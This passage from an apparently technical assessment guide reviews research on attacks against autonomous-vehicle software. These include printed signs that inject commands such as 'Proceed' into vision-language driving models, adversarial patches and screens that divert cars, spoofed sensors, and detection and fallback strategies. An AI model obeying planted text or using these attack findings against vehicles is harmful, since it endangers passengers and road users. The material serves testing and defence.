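It is hard to tell from outside how many cars use such models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* that manufacturers typically do not disclose which model a vehicle relies on. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* that the need to respond in real time still limits the use of vision-language models in safety-critical control, and that they serve mostly as auxiliary parts, describing or explaining a scene. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models go further, writing out a short reason and then predicting the car's path. But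 neither the publication of such a model nor a voice assistant in the cabin, like the one in some Waymo cars, shows that a language model steers a car in service. An assessor therefore has to ask the operator whether a learned model chooses the path, and what can overrule it.

### Signs that act as commands

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, tested whether a readable sign could override a driving model's decision. A separate language model first proposes short commands, learns which ones failed and builds up a small dictionary. A search program then tries those commands in different colours and keeps the sign that works on the most images.

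The driving task came from DriveLM, a system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and ends with a driving action, such as stopping or turning left. The researchers ran it with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B. They digitally added the signs to recorded street photographs and counted an attack as successful when the model output the action the attacker wanted.

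GPT-4o output the attacker's action in 81.8% of cases with the signs, compared with 6.2% without a sign. The rate with signs was 81.9% on photographs that the researchers had not used to design them. InternVL output the attacker's action 54.7% of the time with the signs and 29.4% without one, so the signs raised its rate by only about 25 percentage points.

Words mattered more than colours. In attacks meant to make the car proceed, the full method succeeded 84.2% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 66.2% for well-chosen words in plain colours and 58.3% for well-chosen colours with a random command from the dictionary. Colour could still decide the outcome in a single scene, as when a "Proceed" sign shown while pedestrians were crossing failed in one colour scheme and worked in another. A car ignoring one black-and-white sign is therefore weak evidence that it would ignore others.

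Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also made GPT-4o choose a left turn. Burbano and colleagues give examples but no success rates. Passers-by are less likely to report a sign they cannot read, so these attacks may be harder to detect. In another example, the model stopped correctly at an ordinary stop sign but chose to turn left when the planted sign was also in view.

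The researchers also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another small vehicle. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the blocking vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL's rates were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. These rates measure the commands the models gave in response to photographs, not collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and the risk of hitting something, then recommended going forward because of the sign. Since GPT-4o had recognized the vehicle, a test of object detection would have missed this failure.

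Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car or a model trained specially for driving, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models are not necessarily safer. The researchers attribute the attacks' higher success rate against GPT-4o to its better reading, and models have become better at reading since then.

Ling and colleagues put printed commands on ordinary objects, without knowing what the user would ask the system. Across ten vision-language models, the commands worked as intended in 70% to 98% of simulated trials, and in over 80% of trials on a ground robot with a camera. The tasks included navigation and answering questions, but not driving in traffic.

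Models trained to drive may be harder to command. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) gave malicious instructions to two Alpamayo models, which largely ignored them when the text was clean. This is some evidence that the *CHAI* results don't apply to every driving model, although the instructions were typed rather than shown on a sign.

Garbled text did more harm. The researchers scrambled words, changed capitals or added stray characters in harmless instructions, then ran 50 scenes in a closed-loop simulator. They counted an attack as successful if the car strayed clearly further from the correct path than it did with clean text, over a sustained period. That happened in 72% of runs with the older model and 48% with the newer one. A speech recogniser that misheard a passenger could also garble text this way, which would be a fault rather than an attack.

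The explanations these models write were a poor guide to their driving. A garbled instruction often changed the explanation but hardly changed the path, and sometimes it changed the path but hardly changed the explanation, so an assessor should not accept a sensible explanation as evidence of a safe path. Some inputs also made the explanation much longer, so the model took longer to produce a path, which would lengthen the taxi's stopping distance.

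### Posters that mislead several models

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compares three vision-language driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, under attack from adversarial patches, which contain no readable command. The researchers placed the patches on advertising panels in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene, a car travelling at 30 km/h passed a bus shelter displaying the patch as it approached a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, a car travelling at 85 km/h on a motorway, with a concrete barrier to its right, passed a billboard displaying the patch.

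The researchers measured how often the models recommended the unsafe action, which was accelerating in the first scene and turning right in the second. The three models did so in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with a patch, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The researchers did not report a control with an ordinary advertisement, so it is unclear how much of the increase any bright poster would have caused. They also did not measure whether the recommendations led to crashes.

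The bad advice persisted for six to eight frames in a row on average. At two frames a second, that is three to four seconds, or 43 to 54 m on the reference ride. A filter that requires the same output from three to five frames would therefore have accepted the advice.

LeapVAD, which has a component that picks out critical objects, mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames despite the patch, compared with 21.2% for Dolphins. But it still gave the unsafe advice to accelerate in 68.4% of frames. If both counts cover the same frames, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian and advised accelerating in at least 16.6% of them.

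Burbano and colleagues found patches much less effective against another vision-language model, which had to choose a rooftop for a drone to land on. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The two teams used different models, tasks and ways of designing patches, so results for one system are a poor guide to results for another.

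The 2025 study by Fernandez and colleagues tested each patch on the two models it was not designed for, because someone who puts up a poster does not know which model each passing car runs. The unsafe advice appeared in 58% to 74% of frames, compared with 72% to 86% on the intended model. The study's headline transfer rate of 73% to 91% is the ratio between these two kinds of result, not a success rate. At least one of the ratios also looks wrong. By the study's own formula, the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive at the crossing should score about 1.01, but the published value is 0.85. The raw rates are safer to rely on, but they are not precise either, since OmniDrive's rate on the crossing was 71.8% in the 2026 study and 84.4% in the 2025 one.

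Between 58% and 64% of the attacks still succeeded against a defence that combines the answers of several models. The researchers trace most of the weakness to the image encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers for the language model. Two of the three models use closely related encoders, and patches transferred more easily between those two.

### Planners that choose from a list of paths

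Many end-to-end models choose from a fixed list of candidate paths, in some cases more than 16,000. They score each path based on the camera images and drive the one with the highest score. When a safe path and an unsafe one have similar scores, a small change in the image can make the model choose the unsafe one.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners on recorded driving scenes. They digitally added a patch to the vehicles ahead and measured the share of scenes in which the chosen path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

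| Planner | No patch | Random pattern | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random pattern barely changed the collision rates, so the patch's effect comes from its design. But random patterns scored between 42% and 55% on the researchers' own attack success rate, so that measure is not much use to an assessor. Collision rates are a better guide.

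Slightly changing every pixel of the front camera image raised the collision rate much more, to between 25.8% and 50.7%. But an attacker would have to alter the camera feed inside the car to do this, so the attack belongs in the same group as compromised sensor software. Neither test was closed-loop, because the recorded scene did not react to the path the model chose.

### Diverting a car along a chosen route

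In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to change where a car goes without making it crash. In their attack, JackZebra, another vehicle drives about 12 m ahead of the car with a screen on its back. A rear-facing camera records how the car responds, and software changes the picture on the screen to make the car steer left, steer right or keep straight.

The researchers ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on 39 pairs of routes. Each pair had a normal route and a diverted one that turned differently at one, two or three junctions. They attacked SimLingo, a driving model that includes a language model, and TCP, a smaller driving network without one.

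A hijacking counted as successful if the car came within 6 m of the attacker's chosen place before a time limit, such as ten minutes. Route compliance was the share of the diverted route that the car covered. Both models were hijacked on 34 of the 39 routes, and average compliance was 91.4% for SimLingo and 92.9% for TCP. On routes with three junctions, 10 of 13 hijackings succeeded with each model. Some failures came from simulator crashes or roads too narrow for the two vehicles, so they are not evidence that the models can withstand the attack.

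The physical test was much more modest. A small model car drove indoors behind another that displayed the pictures on a phone, in two places with different floors and lighting. A server ran the driving model, and the car was always instructed to go straight. Without an attack, its steering averaged within 1.4 degrees of straight ahead. Pictures designed to turn it left produced an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, and those designed to turn it right produced 13.1 and 10.0 degrees to the right. The test shows that a picture on a physical screen can change a model car's steering. It does not show that anyone can divert a taxi, because the car had no destination and met no junctions or traffic.

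A taxi in traffic would be a harder target for several reasons. At 50 km/h, it would cover a 12 m gap in less than 0.9 seconds. If it kept two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, it would be 28 m away, and the screen would look less than half as wide as at 12 m. The simulated cars relied mainly on one front camera, whereas a robotaxi may also match LiDAR scans against a map. In the main tests, the attacker could also use the driving model itself to design the pictures. That access may matter less than it seems, because pictures designed on one version of TCP made two other versions cover the whole diverted route in six of eight cases, and 79% and 89% of it in the other two.

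### What defences for these models gain

Sun and colleagues tried a filter that blurs parts of the image with unusually sharp detail, which patches tend to have. It cut successful hijackings on one-junction routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. But in the four additional attacks that counted as failures, the car still covered 98% to 99% of the diverted route, so passengers would have ended up almost exactly where the attacker wanted them.

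*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts each image as clean, patched or covered in faint noise. It paints patches grey, and for noise it adds corrective words to the model's instructions. Peng and colleagues tested it by asking the Dolphins model questions about driving scenes. Averaged over five levels of attack, scores for answers about patched traffic signs rose from 52.5 to 56.3 out of 100. Against noise, the average gain was about one point, and at the strongest level scores for answers about traffic lights fell from 59.0 to 54.8. The software sorted driving images correctly 72% of the time. Peng and colleagues did not test written commands or let the model drive, and the software may not recognise a readable sign as a patch.

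Teymoorianfard and colleagues countered garbled instructions with simple rules that convert the text to lower case, strip out odd characters and match misspelt words to a short list before the model receives it. In a test that allowed the attacker repeated tries, the rate at which attacks changed the older Alpamayo model's reasoning fell from 83.6% to 42.8%. The rules would not stop a correctly spelt malicious command.

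A car could also ignore all written text except official signs. Burbano and colleagues object that it could not then follow a road worker's hand-held sign, and that checking who is giving an instruction is impractical on a public street. They want the model to judge whether an instruction suits the situation, but have not built such a defence.

### Whether a separate check could refuse a bad instruction

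All these results would matter less in a car with separate software that can override the model. A collision check could brake for anything that LiDAR or radar detects in the path, and a rule layer could keep the car from running a red light. None of these teams tested such a car. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a safety filter between the planner's output and the wheels, but their four planners had none, and they did not measure the effect of adding one.

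Two studies give indirect evidence that a collision check would help. In the *CHAI* tests, the dangerous commands sent the car towards pedestrians or a stationary vehicle. A printed sign does not change how LiDAR detects these obstacles, so the attacker would also have to fool the LiDAR. The patches in *Off the Rails* mainly caused collisions, and rarely made the planners choose paths that left the road or went the wrong way.

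The cars that JackZebra diverted mostly obeyed traffic rules, so a rule layer would rarely intervene. They crossed none of seven red lights and broke the rule at two of five stop signs, where they stopped once behind the lead vehicle but did not stop again at the line. A collision check would not block a legal left turn onto a clear road. Comparing the car's position with its planned route should catch the diversion soon after the first wrong turn, because the attack does not alter the satellite signal or the map. Sun and colleagues also suggest cross-checking the camera against map, satellite and inertial data, but they did not test this.

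A command to stop would also pass both kinds of check, because a stationary taxi hits nothing and usually breaks no rule. The passengers would be stranded, much as they are when someone stands in front of the car.

The check also has to be truly separate. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already have learned scores for collision risk, but they calculate those scores from the same camera images they use for everything else. When Bouzidi and colleagues altered the front camera image, collisions rose from 9.5% to 45.0% of scenes for GTRS-Aug and from 7.9% to 25.8% for GTRS-Dense.

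A tester could park the delivery van in the taxi's lane on a closed track with a "Proceed" board on it, then repeat the approach with a blank board and with other wordings, colours and languages. The log should record both what the model recommended and what the taxi did. If the model recommends driving on and the collision check stops the taxi 5 m short of the van, the model has failed even though the car has passed. The tester could then try a board with an instruction to turn left, which the collision check might allow.

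## Judging whether a fooled sensor makes the car drive dangerously

Most published attack success rates describe one component, such as the share of camera images in which a detector misses a sign. To rate the altered stop sign, an assessor needs to know how often the taxi drives over the stop line. The two figures can differ widely, because the car can still behave safely when one component fails.

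### Between the detector and the brakes

Perception software rarely acts on a single image. A tracker links detections from successive images into one object and keeps that object for a while after the detections stop. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses settings from Apollo, in which the tracker creates an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. Another published tracker drops an object after 40 misses. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues, trackers typically keep a lost object for three seconds at most, far less than the sign memory they found in production cars.

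Suppose a tracker has already picked up a stop sign and drops it after 10 misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign in each frame with probability 0.7, independently of the other frames, the chance that it hides the sign in all 10 frames of a given run is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If the probability per frame is 0.95, that chance is 60%.

There are many chances for such a run as the car approaches the sign. At 20 images a second, the reference ride's camera records about 32 images between 45 m and 23 m from the sign. The chance of at least 10 misses in a row among them is 21% at a miss rate of 0.7 and 98% at 0.95.

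Real misses are not independent, because successive images are nearly alike. Suppose the overall miss rate stays at 0.7, but after one miss the chance of another is 0.9. The chance that a given run of 10 images is all misses is then 0.7 × 0.9⁹, or 27%, about ten times what it would be if misses were independent. Clustering like this usually favours the attacker, so a calculation that assumes independence tends to understate the danger.

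Detectors miss distant signs more often than near ones, and a miss at 60 m does no harm if the tracker picks up the sign in time to brake. An attack that hides a sign in 70% of frames may therefore never delay the braking if the car is far from the sign in nearly all of those frames.

Other sensors or the map can also correct the error, and a cautious planner gives perception more time. If the taxi slows to 30 km/h before every junction, it needs about 10 m to stop instead of 23 m, so it can detect the sign much later and still stop at the line.

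### Stop-sign attacks on a whole driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how much these effects matter. They printed stop signs carrying published attacks, filmed them on a real road from 45 m to 4 m away, and recorded how often four detectors found each sign in nine distance bands. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), deleting correct detections at random to match the measured rates. The car used a tracker, Apollo's planner and ordinary speed and steering controllers. They ran each of the five combinations of attack and detector ten times at each speed.

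Averaged over distance, the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, yet the car never crossed the stop line because the tracker always picked up the sign while there was still room to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and one detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

The 71% figure shows that a component's failure rate can mean little without a baseline. That detector never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 m either, and it missed it 66% of the time when averaged over the same nine bands, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

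The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the distances that determine whether the car stops. Against one detector, the average miss rate rose from 41% to 62%, and the share of runs in which the car crossed the line at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. At 25 mph, that share reached only 10%, even after a further adjustment.

The original results of zero also depended on how hard the car braked. From 35 mph, a car stops in about 20 m if it brakes at 6 m/s² and about 36 m at 3.4 m/s². With braking limited to 3.4 m/s², one of the original attacks made the car cross the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The researchers first tested an older attack, which hides a pedestrian with a printed T-shirt, without changing it. It led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs on average.

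The study is therefore strong evidence that an attack's success rate against a single component poorly predicts how the car will drive, but it is only weak evidence that the older attacks are harmless. The simulated car relied on cameras to find the sign, and Wang, Luo and colleagues say the effect on real cars remains unclear.

### Attacks on complete driving programs

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three open-source entries to the CARLA Leaderboard, a research competition for programs that drive in the CARLA simulator. Each program surrounds its learned model with other software, which the researchers left unchanged in their first tests. They put patches at two places in a simulated town where all three programs drove without errors when there was no patch.

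Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. The researchers repeated the test three times on one of them, TCP, with the same result. A patch of random noise had no effect on TCP.

Patches designed to steer the car failed at first. They changed the direction chosen by the learned models in TCP and another program, NEAT, but not the car's steering. Both programs override the model when its path points too far from the next satellite waypoint. Even when the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, the car stayed in its lane. With the override switched off, the patch pushed TCP out of its lane, but NEAT still followed the bend, probably because of its steering controller. The researchers calculate that the override alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

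This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' results, in which a screen on a lead vehicle diverted TCP on 34 of 39 simulated routes. Their screen changed its picture as the car responded, which can make up for a weak response, whereas Wong and colleagues used fixed patches. The two teams also used different versions of CARLA and different routes. Before attributing either result to TCP itself, an assessor should check whether the satellite override was active in both.

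### Where errors shrink and where they grow

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*. For each attack, they drew a graph that traces the interference through the software errors it causes to its effect on the road, with the conditions each step needs. Two specialists drew every graph separately and then resolved their disagreements.

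The review found that researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors. Testing on simplified software was another problem. One published attack makes a prediction model expect a parked car to move, but it would probably fail against Apollo, which does not predict the movement of nearly stationary objects.

Later stages can also make an error worse. Using recorded road data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the software stopped predicting its movement. Tracking, which protected the simulated car from altered stop signs, can therefore also prolong a brief error. In another test, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and a detector that combined LiDAR and cameras missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.

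These demonstrations used recordings, so no car reacted to the errors. The graphs show possible routes to harm, but not how likely each one is. They also leave out end-to-end driving models, the kind that Sun and colleagues attacked.

### What physical cars have added

A test can use a real camera and real motors and still not show how dangerous an attack is. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines in front of small research cars, running ten trials for each attack and ten with no attack. The average steering deviation was 0.274 with the false lines and 0.018 without them, on the scale of the car's steering commands. The researchers warn that steering deviation does not directly measure lane departures or collisions.

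Another of their attacks altered every third camera image using the car's own computer, which raised processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 69%. The steering deviation of 0.419 therefore reflects both the altered images and the overloaded computer, whereas a sticker on a sign would not overload the computer.

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, used a full-size Audi Q8 at three junctions. They altered the numbers that perception had already produced to describe the car's motion and the surrounding traffic. The final point of the predicted path was up to about 8 m off, compared with less than 0.08 m without an attack. But the predictions never reached the steering or brakes. In a closed-loop test, where the car's actions change what it senses next, the software might have corrected the error, or the error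 might have grown.

### A test for the reference ride

A whole-car test of the altered stop sign could follow these steps:

1. Write down the scenario and the expected harm: the taxi approaches a junction at 50 km/h while a lorry crosses.
2. Use the control signs and alternating runs of the camera test. If the taxi already fails with a control sign, the scenario cannot show what the attack adds.
3. Vary the starting position and the traffic between runs.
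4. Record the detector's output, the tracker's output, the planned path and what the car did, so that a failure can be traced to its source.
5. Score every run with all the measures below, including those that the attack was not meant to affect.

| Measure | What counts on the reference ride | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Any contact, with the speed at impact | An empty junction cannot produce one |
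| Lane departure | The taxi's side crosses the line, 0.8 m from its normal position | A steering deviation alone does not show it |
| Hard braking | Slowing by more than 3 m/s² | The car may also brake hard without an attack |
| Needless stop | Stopping when no obstacle or rule requires it | A safe stop can look like a success |
| Wrong route | Leaving the planned roads, with the place where the ride ends | The driving may look normal throughout |

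Anyone testing the altered sign also needs to count the runs in which the taxi crosses the stop line, since in most of them it will not meet a lorry.

The 3 m/s² threshold comes from Sun and colleagues, whose results show why the baseline matters. Their simulated car averaged 97 hard brakes when it drove the diverted routes without an attack, and 44 when the attacker's vehicle led it along them. A tester who counted only hard brakes would have concluded that the attack made the car drive more smoothly. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a 2026 study of false data sent between cars, handled the baseline better by counting needless braking only on simulated roads where the car had cruised normally. The car braked on 9 of 12 such roads and lost 11.7 km/h on average.

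Teymoorianfard and colleagues counted a deviation only if it was sustained and larger than that of a clean run, because simulator runs vary even without an attack. An average over the whole run can hide a short, dangerous swerve, and a deviation at a single step may be noise.

Combined scores lose information about how a car failed. *AD²* calculates a driving score by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. If a collision halves the score, a taxi that hits a cyclist and finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that stops harmlessly halfway. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts collisions, road departures, route deviations, blockages and timeouts separately, which distinguishes a car that freezes from one that an attacker steers.

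Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, by the same 95% calculation as for the camera tests. This limit applies to each combination of speed and attack that had no failures in the original stop-sign tests. Small differences from the baseline are also weak evidence. For example, the taxi might cross the line in 3 of 30 attack runs and 0 of 30 baseline runs. If the stickers had no effect and three of the 60 runs failed anyway, all three would fall in the same group about 24% of the time. With six failures, all six would fall in the same group about 2% of the time.

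The tester should report the failures and total runs for each condition, the miss rate by distance, the software version, the sensors in use and any safety function that was switched off. Nobody can tell whether a result applies to the taxi in service without knowing which sensors were in use and which safety functions were off.

### How a simulator can mislead

A simulator can make an attack look more effective than it would be on the road. Wong and colleagues switched off lighting effects on their patches because simulated daylight bleached the colours. A printed patch on a street has to work in whatever light there is, so the patches may work less well outdoors than they did in the simulator, where they stopped all three programs. Leaving out LiDAR, radar or a map that the real car uses can have a similar effect.

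A simulator can also make a car look safer than it is. Wang, Luo and colleagues deleted detections at random, which produced fewer long runs of misses than clustered errors would have. One attack hid the sign from the detector in only 5% of frames, possibly because its designers had attacked a different version of the detector. A weak copy of an attack makes any car look robust. Noise-free sensor data can hide errors too, as it did with Apollo's position software.

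A tester can check the simulation on a track before relying on it. The tester drives past the printed sign at 50 km/h, with the junction closed, and records which frames contain a detection. If the real misses come in longer runs than the simulated ones, the tester can replay the recorded sequence in the simulator instead of drawing misses at random. This keeps the misses clustered as they were on the track, but it works only while the simulated taxi stays close to the recorded speed and path. Once the taxi brakes or swerves, the recording no longer matches what its camera would capture.

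## Detecting an attack and choosing what the car does next

The simulated car in the stop-sign tests ran no software to detect attacks, though a real taxi can. Whether such software protects the passengers depends on how often its alarms are right and what the taxi does after an alarm.

### Looking for contradictions

Fooling one sensor usually leaves the taxi's other information intact, so the most general way to detect an attack is to look for contradictions. If a roadside laser removes the delivery van from the LiDAR point cloud, the camera and radar still detect it. Software that compares the three can raise an alarm even if the LiDAR data looks normal on its own.

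The car can also check whether a detected object is physically plausible. A van on an open road would not normally first appear 15 m ahead, because the LiDAR should have picked it up much earlier. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* cites several detectors based on similar ideas. PhyScout and ADoPT check whether readings are consistent over time, and SAVIOR checks them against physical laws. Shadow-Catcher looks for the shadow behind an object. A solid car 1.8 m wide at 15 m hides a strip 3.6 m wide at 30 m, so if the LiDAR still receives echoes from that strip, the car is probably fake. Checks over time have to allow for a child running out from between parked cars, who also appears suddenly and close by.

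The map adds a third source of evidence. A mapped stop sign missing from the image is a contradiction, and so is a wall across a street that the map shows as open. But the map does not list vans or pedestrians, and roadworks can make a genuine scene contradict it.

### When sensor fusion helps

When two sensors contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which, so the software needs a rule for what to do next. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each miss a real obstacle 10% of the time and each report a false one 1% of the time, independently. A taxi that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses 1% of real obstacles and brakes for false ones about 2% of the time. A taxi that brakes only when both agree brakes for false obstacles just 0.01% of the time, but it misses 19% of real ones.

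An attacker who can fool one sensor can stop a taxi that brakes whenever a single sensor reports an obstacle, or cause a crash if the taxi brakes only when two sensors do. A reasonable compromise is to slow down when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard when two do.

Sensor fusion helps most when an attack affects only one sensor and the others have a clear view of the same area. Researchers have done little testing under other conditions. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, seven examined attacks on sensor fusion, and some of those attacks interfered with only one sensor. Sixteen proposed sensor fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they described.

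Some attacks get past redundancy checks between sensors. Because a camera does not measure distance, false LiDAR points placed along the line of sight to a real car match that car's box in the image. The camera and LiDAR data then seem consistent with an object at the wrong distance. Hallyburton and others published an attack of this kind in 2022. Another team in the review built physical objects that interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at once and got past these checks.

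Khan and colleagues also simulated a false pedestrian by inserting a picture of one into a recorded street image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR scan. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. Khan (2026) simulated the same kind of attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom*.

The 0.74 is weak evidence about sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere list it among those that process LiDAR data. They report no run with the false points alone, so the picture may have contributed nothing. On a road, an attacker would also have to get infrared light past the camera's filter and align the two false signals to within about 10 to 50 ms, in which time the taxi moves 0.14 to 0.7 m.

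*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) concludes that comparing sensors works against an attacker who falsifies one source but fails if the attacker also falsifies the sources used to check it. It recommends sensors with independent weaknesses, or hardware that verifies that nobody has tampered with a sensor's output. Hallyburton and Pajic would protect the sensor first and treat comparison as a second layer. That order makes sense for malicious code, but protecting the sensor doesn't help against a mirror or a poster, because the sensor is then working as designed. Against those attacks, the car has to rely mostly on comparison.

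### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose attacks occur once per million kilometres, the software catches 95% of them, and it raises a false alarm once every 10,000 km. Over a million kilometres, that gives 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The rates are assumptions, so it is worth seeing which of them matter:

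| Case | Real alarms per million km | False alarms per million km | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Software catches every attack | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Attacks ten times rarer | 0.095 | 100 | 0.1% |
| False alarms 100 times rarer | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| Alarm only when two checks agree | 0.90 | 1 | 47% |
| Streets where attacks are 100 times more common | 95 | 100 | 49% |

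Cutting false alarms, for example by requiring two checks to agree, changes the share a great deal, while catching the last 5% of attacks barely changes it. The two-check row is based on the assumptions that the checks catch attacks independently and that only 1 in 100 of one check's false alarms coincides with one from the other. Heavy rain or an out-of-date map could trigger both checks, so the tester has to measure their combined false-alarm rate in ordinary driving. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below one per million kilometres takes about 3 million km of driving without a false alarm.

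The last row gives a reason to pool alarms across a fleet. If three taxis raise the same alarm at one corner within an hour, the operator should send someone to look, because there may be a mirror put up there or the map may be wrong.

Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles when its cars stalled in a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). If each car in a fleet of that size drove 300 km a day, then under the starting assumptions the software would raise 75 false alarms a day, detect about five real attacks a week and miss one roughly every 27 days. If every false alarm stopped a taxi in its lane for ten minutes, the fleet would block lanes for a total of 12.5 hours a day.

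*Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have already experienced sudden stops, along with wrong turns and crashes.

Passengers would see far fewer alarms than staff. A commuter who takes 500 rides of 8 km a year would get a false alarm about every two and a half years and a real one about every 260 years. With a detector 100 times worse, the same commuter would get 40 false alarms a year and would soon learn to ignore them. Remote staff would also be likely to ignore alarms, even with the better detector, because nearly all the alarms they see are false. It helps both groups if the taxi handles weak alarms itself, for example by slowing down a little, and warns people only when someone has to act.

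### Choices after an alarm

The taxi has five basic options, and the best one depends on the road. Traffic on the ring road here moves at 80 km/h, and the taxi needs 52 m to stop from that speed.

| Choice | City street | Ring road | Level crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with less trust in one sensor | Keeps the ride going if other sensors cover the same area | Avoids a stop in fast traffic, if another sensor sees far enough | On the rails, the best choice, because it clears the crossing |
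| Slow down | At 30 km/h the taxi stops in 10 m instead of 23 m | Some slowing helps, but a crawling taxi endangers the traffic behind | Useful on the approach, harmful on the rails |
| Pull over | Often possible within seconds | The hard shoulder or the next exit is the best place to stop | Well before the crossing or beyond it |
| Stop in lane | Right if no sensor can confirm that the road is clear | Only if the taxi cannot steer or sense its surroundings | Right before the barrier; on the rails, the worst choice |
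| Ask remote assistance | Staff may see on camera that an obstacle is false | Better to ask while moving | Ask before entering; on the rails there is no time |

A small software change can reduce how much the car relies on a sensor. If the position filter gives a satellite reading the same variance as its own estimate, the gain, or the weight given to the reading, is 0.5. Multiplying the reading's variance by 100 cuts the gain to about 0.01, so the taxi almost ignores the satellites without switching them off. The risk is discounting the wrong sensor, since a majority vote rejects the correct one if an attack has misled two sensors out of three.

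The car's safe speed is set by how far ahead its remaining sensors can confirm that the road is clear. By the formula for the reference ride, a taxi that can confirm 15 m of clear road should drive no faster than 39 km/h.

At a level crossing, the order in which the car acts matters more than which action it chooses. A taxi 5 m long has to travel 15 m to clear a crossing 10 m wide. That takes 1.1 s at 50 km/h and 9 s at 6 km/h, and a train at 120 km/h covers 300 m in those 9 s. The taxi should therefore run its checks before it reaches the barrier and enter only if there is room on the far side. Until it has cleared the crossing, it should react only to a confirmed obstacle.

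Remote help works badly when many cars request it at once. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but occasionally asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived together that answers came late and cars added to the congestion, according to the Cyprus Mail article. This was not an attack, but an attacker who triggered alarms across a district could create the same queue, and one who jammed the cars' link to staff would leave them without any answer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in the same article that operators need backup remote staff for such failures.

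### How a stop can serve the attacker

Software that stops the taxi whenever a check finds a contradiction makes the taxi easier to strand, which may be all a robber or protester wants. Crude interference is enough to make a check fail, whereas steering the taxi into oncoming traffic requires a false position that passes every check.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, lets a car leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. This is sensible for a broken brake, but it also means that someone can hold the taxi in place, and prolong the danger, for as long as they keep up the interference.

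The Wuhan stoppage shows the scale this could reach. According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with their cloud servers and stopped where they were, as their minimal risk strategy prescribed, and several rear-end crashes followed. A fault caused the stoppage, but deliberately jamming the link might have had the same effect.

The best remedy is to let the taxi keep moving slowly whenever it can still confirm the road ahead. At 20 km/h, it takes 20 seconds to travel 110 m, the longest range in the roadside laser tests. In two minutes it travels almost 700 m, which is often far enough to reach a busier street. An assessor should therefore record both whether the taxi stops safely and how long an attacker can hold it in one place.

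### When a person blocks the way

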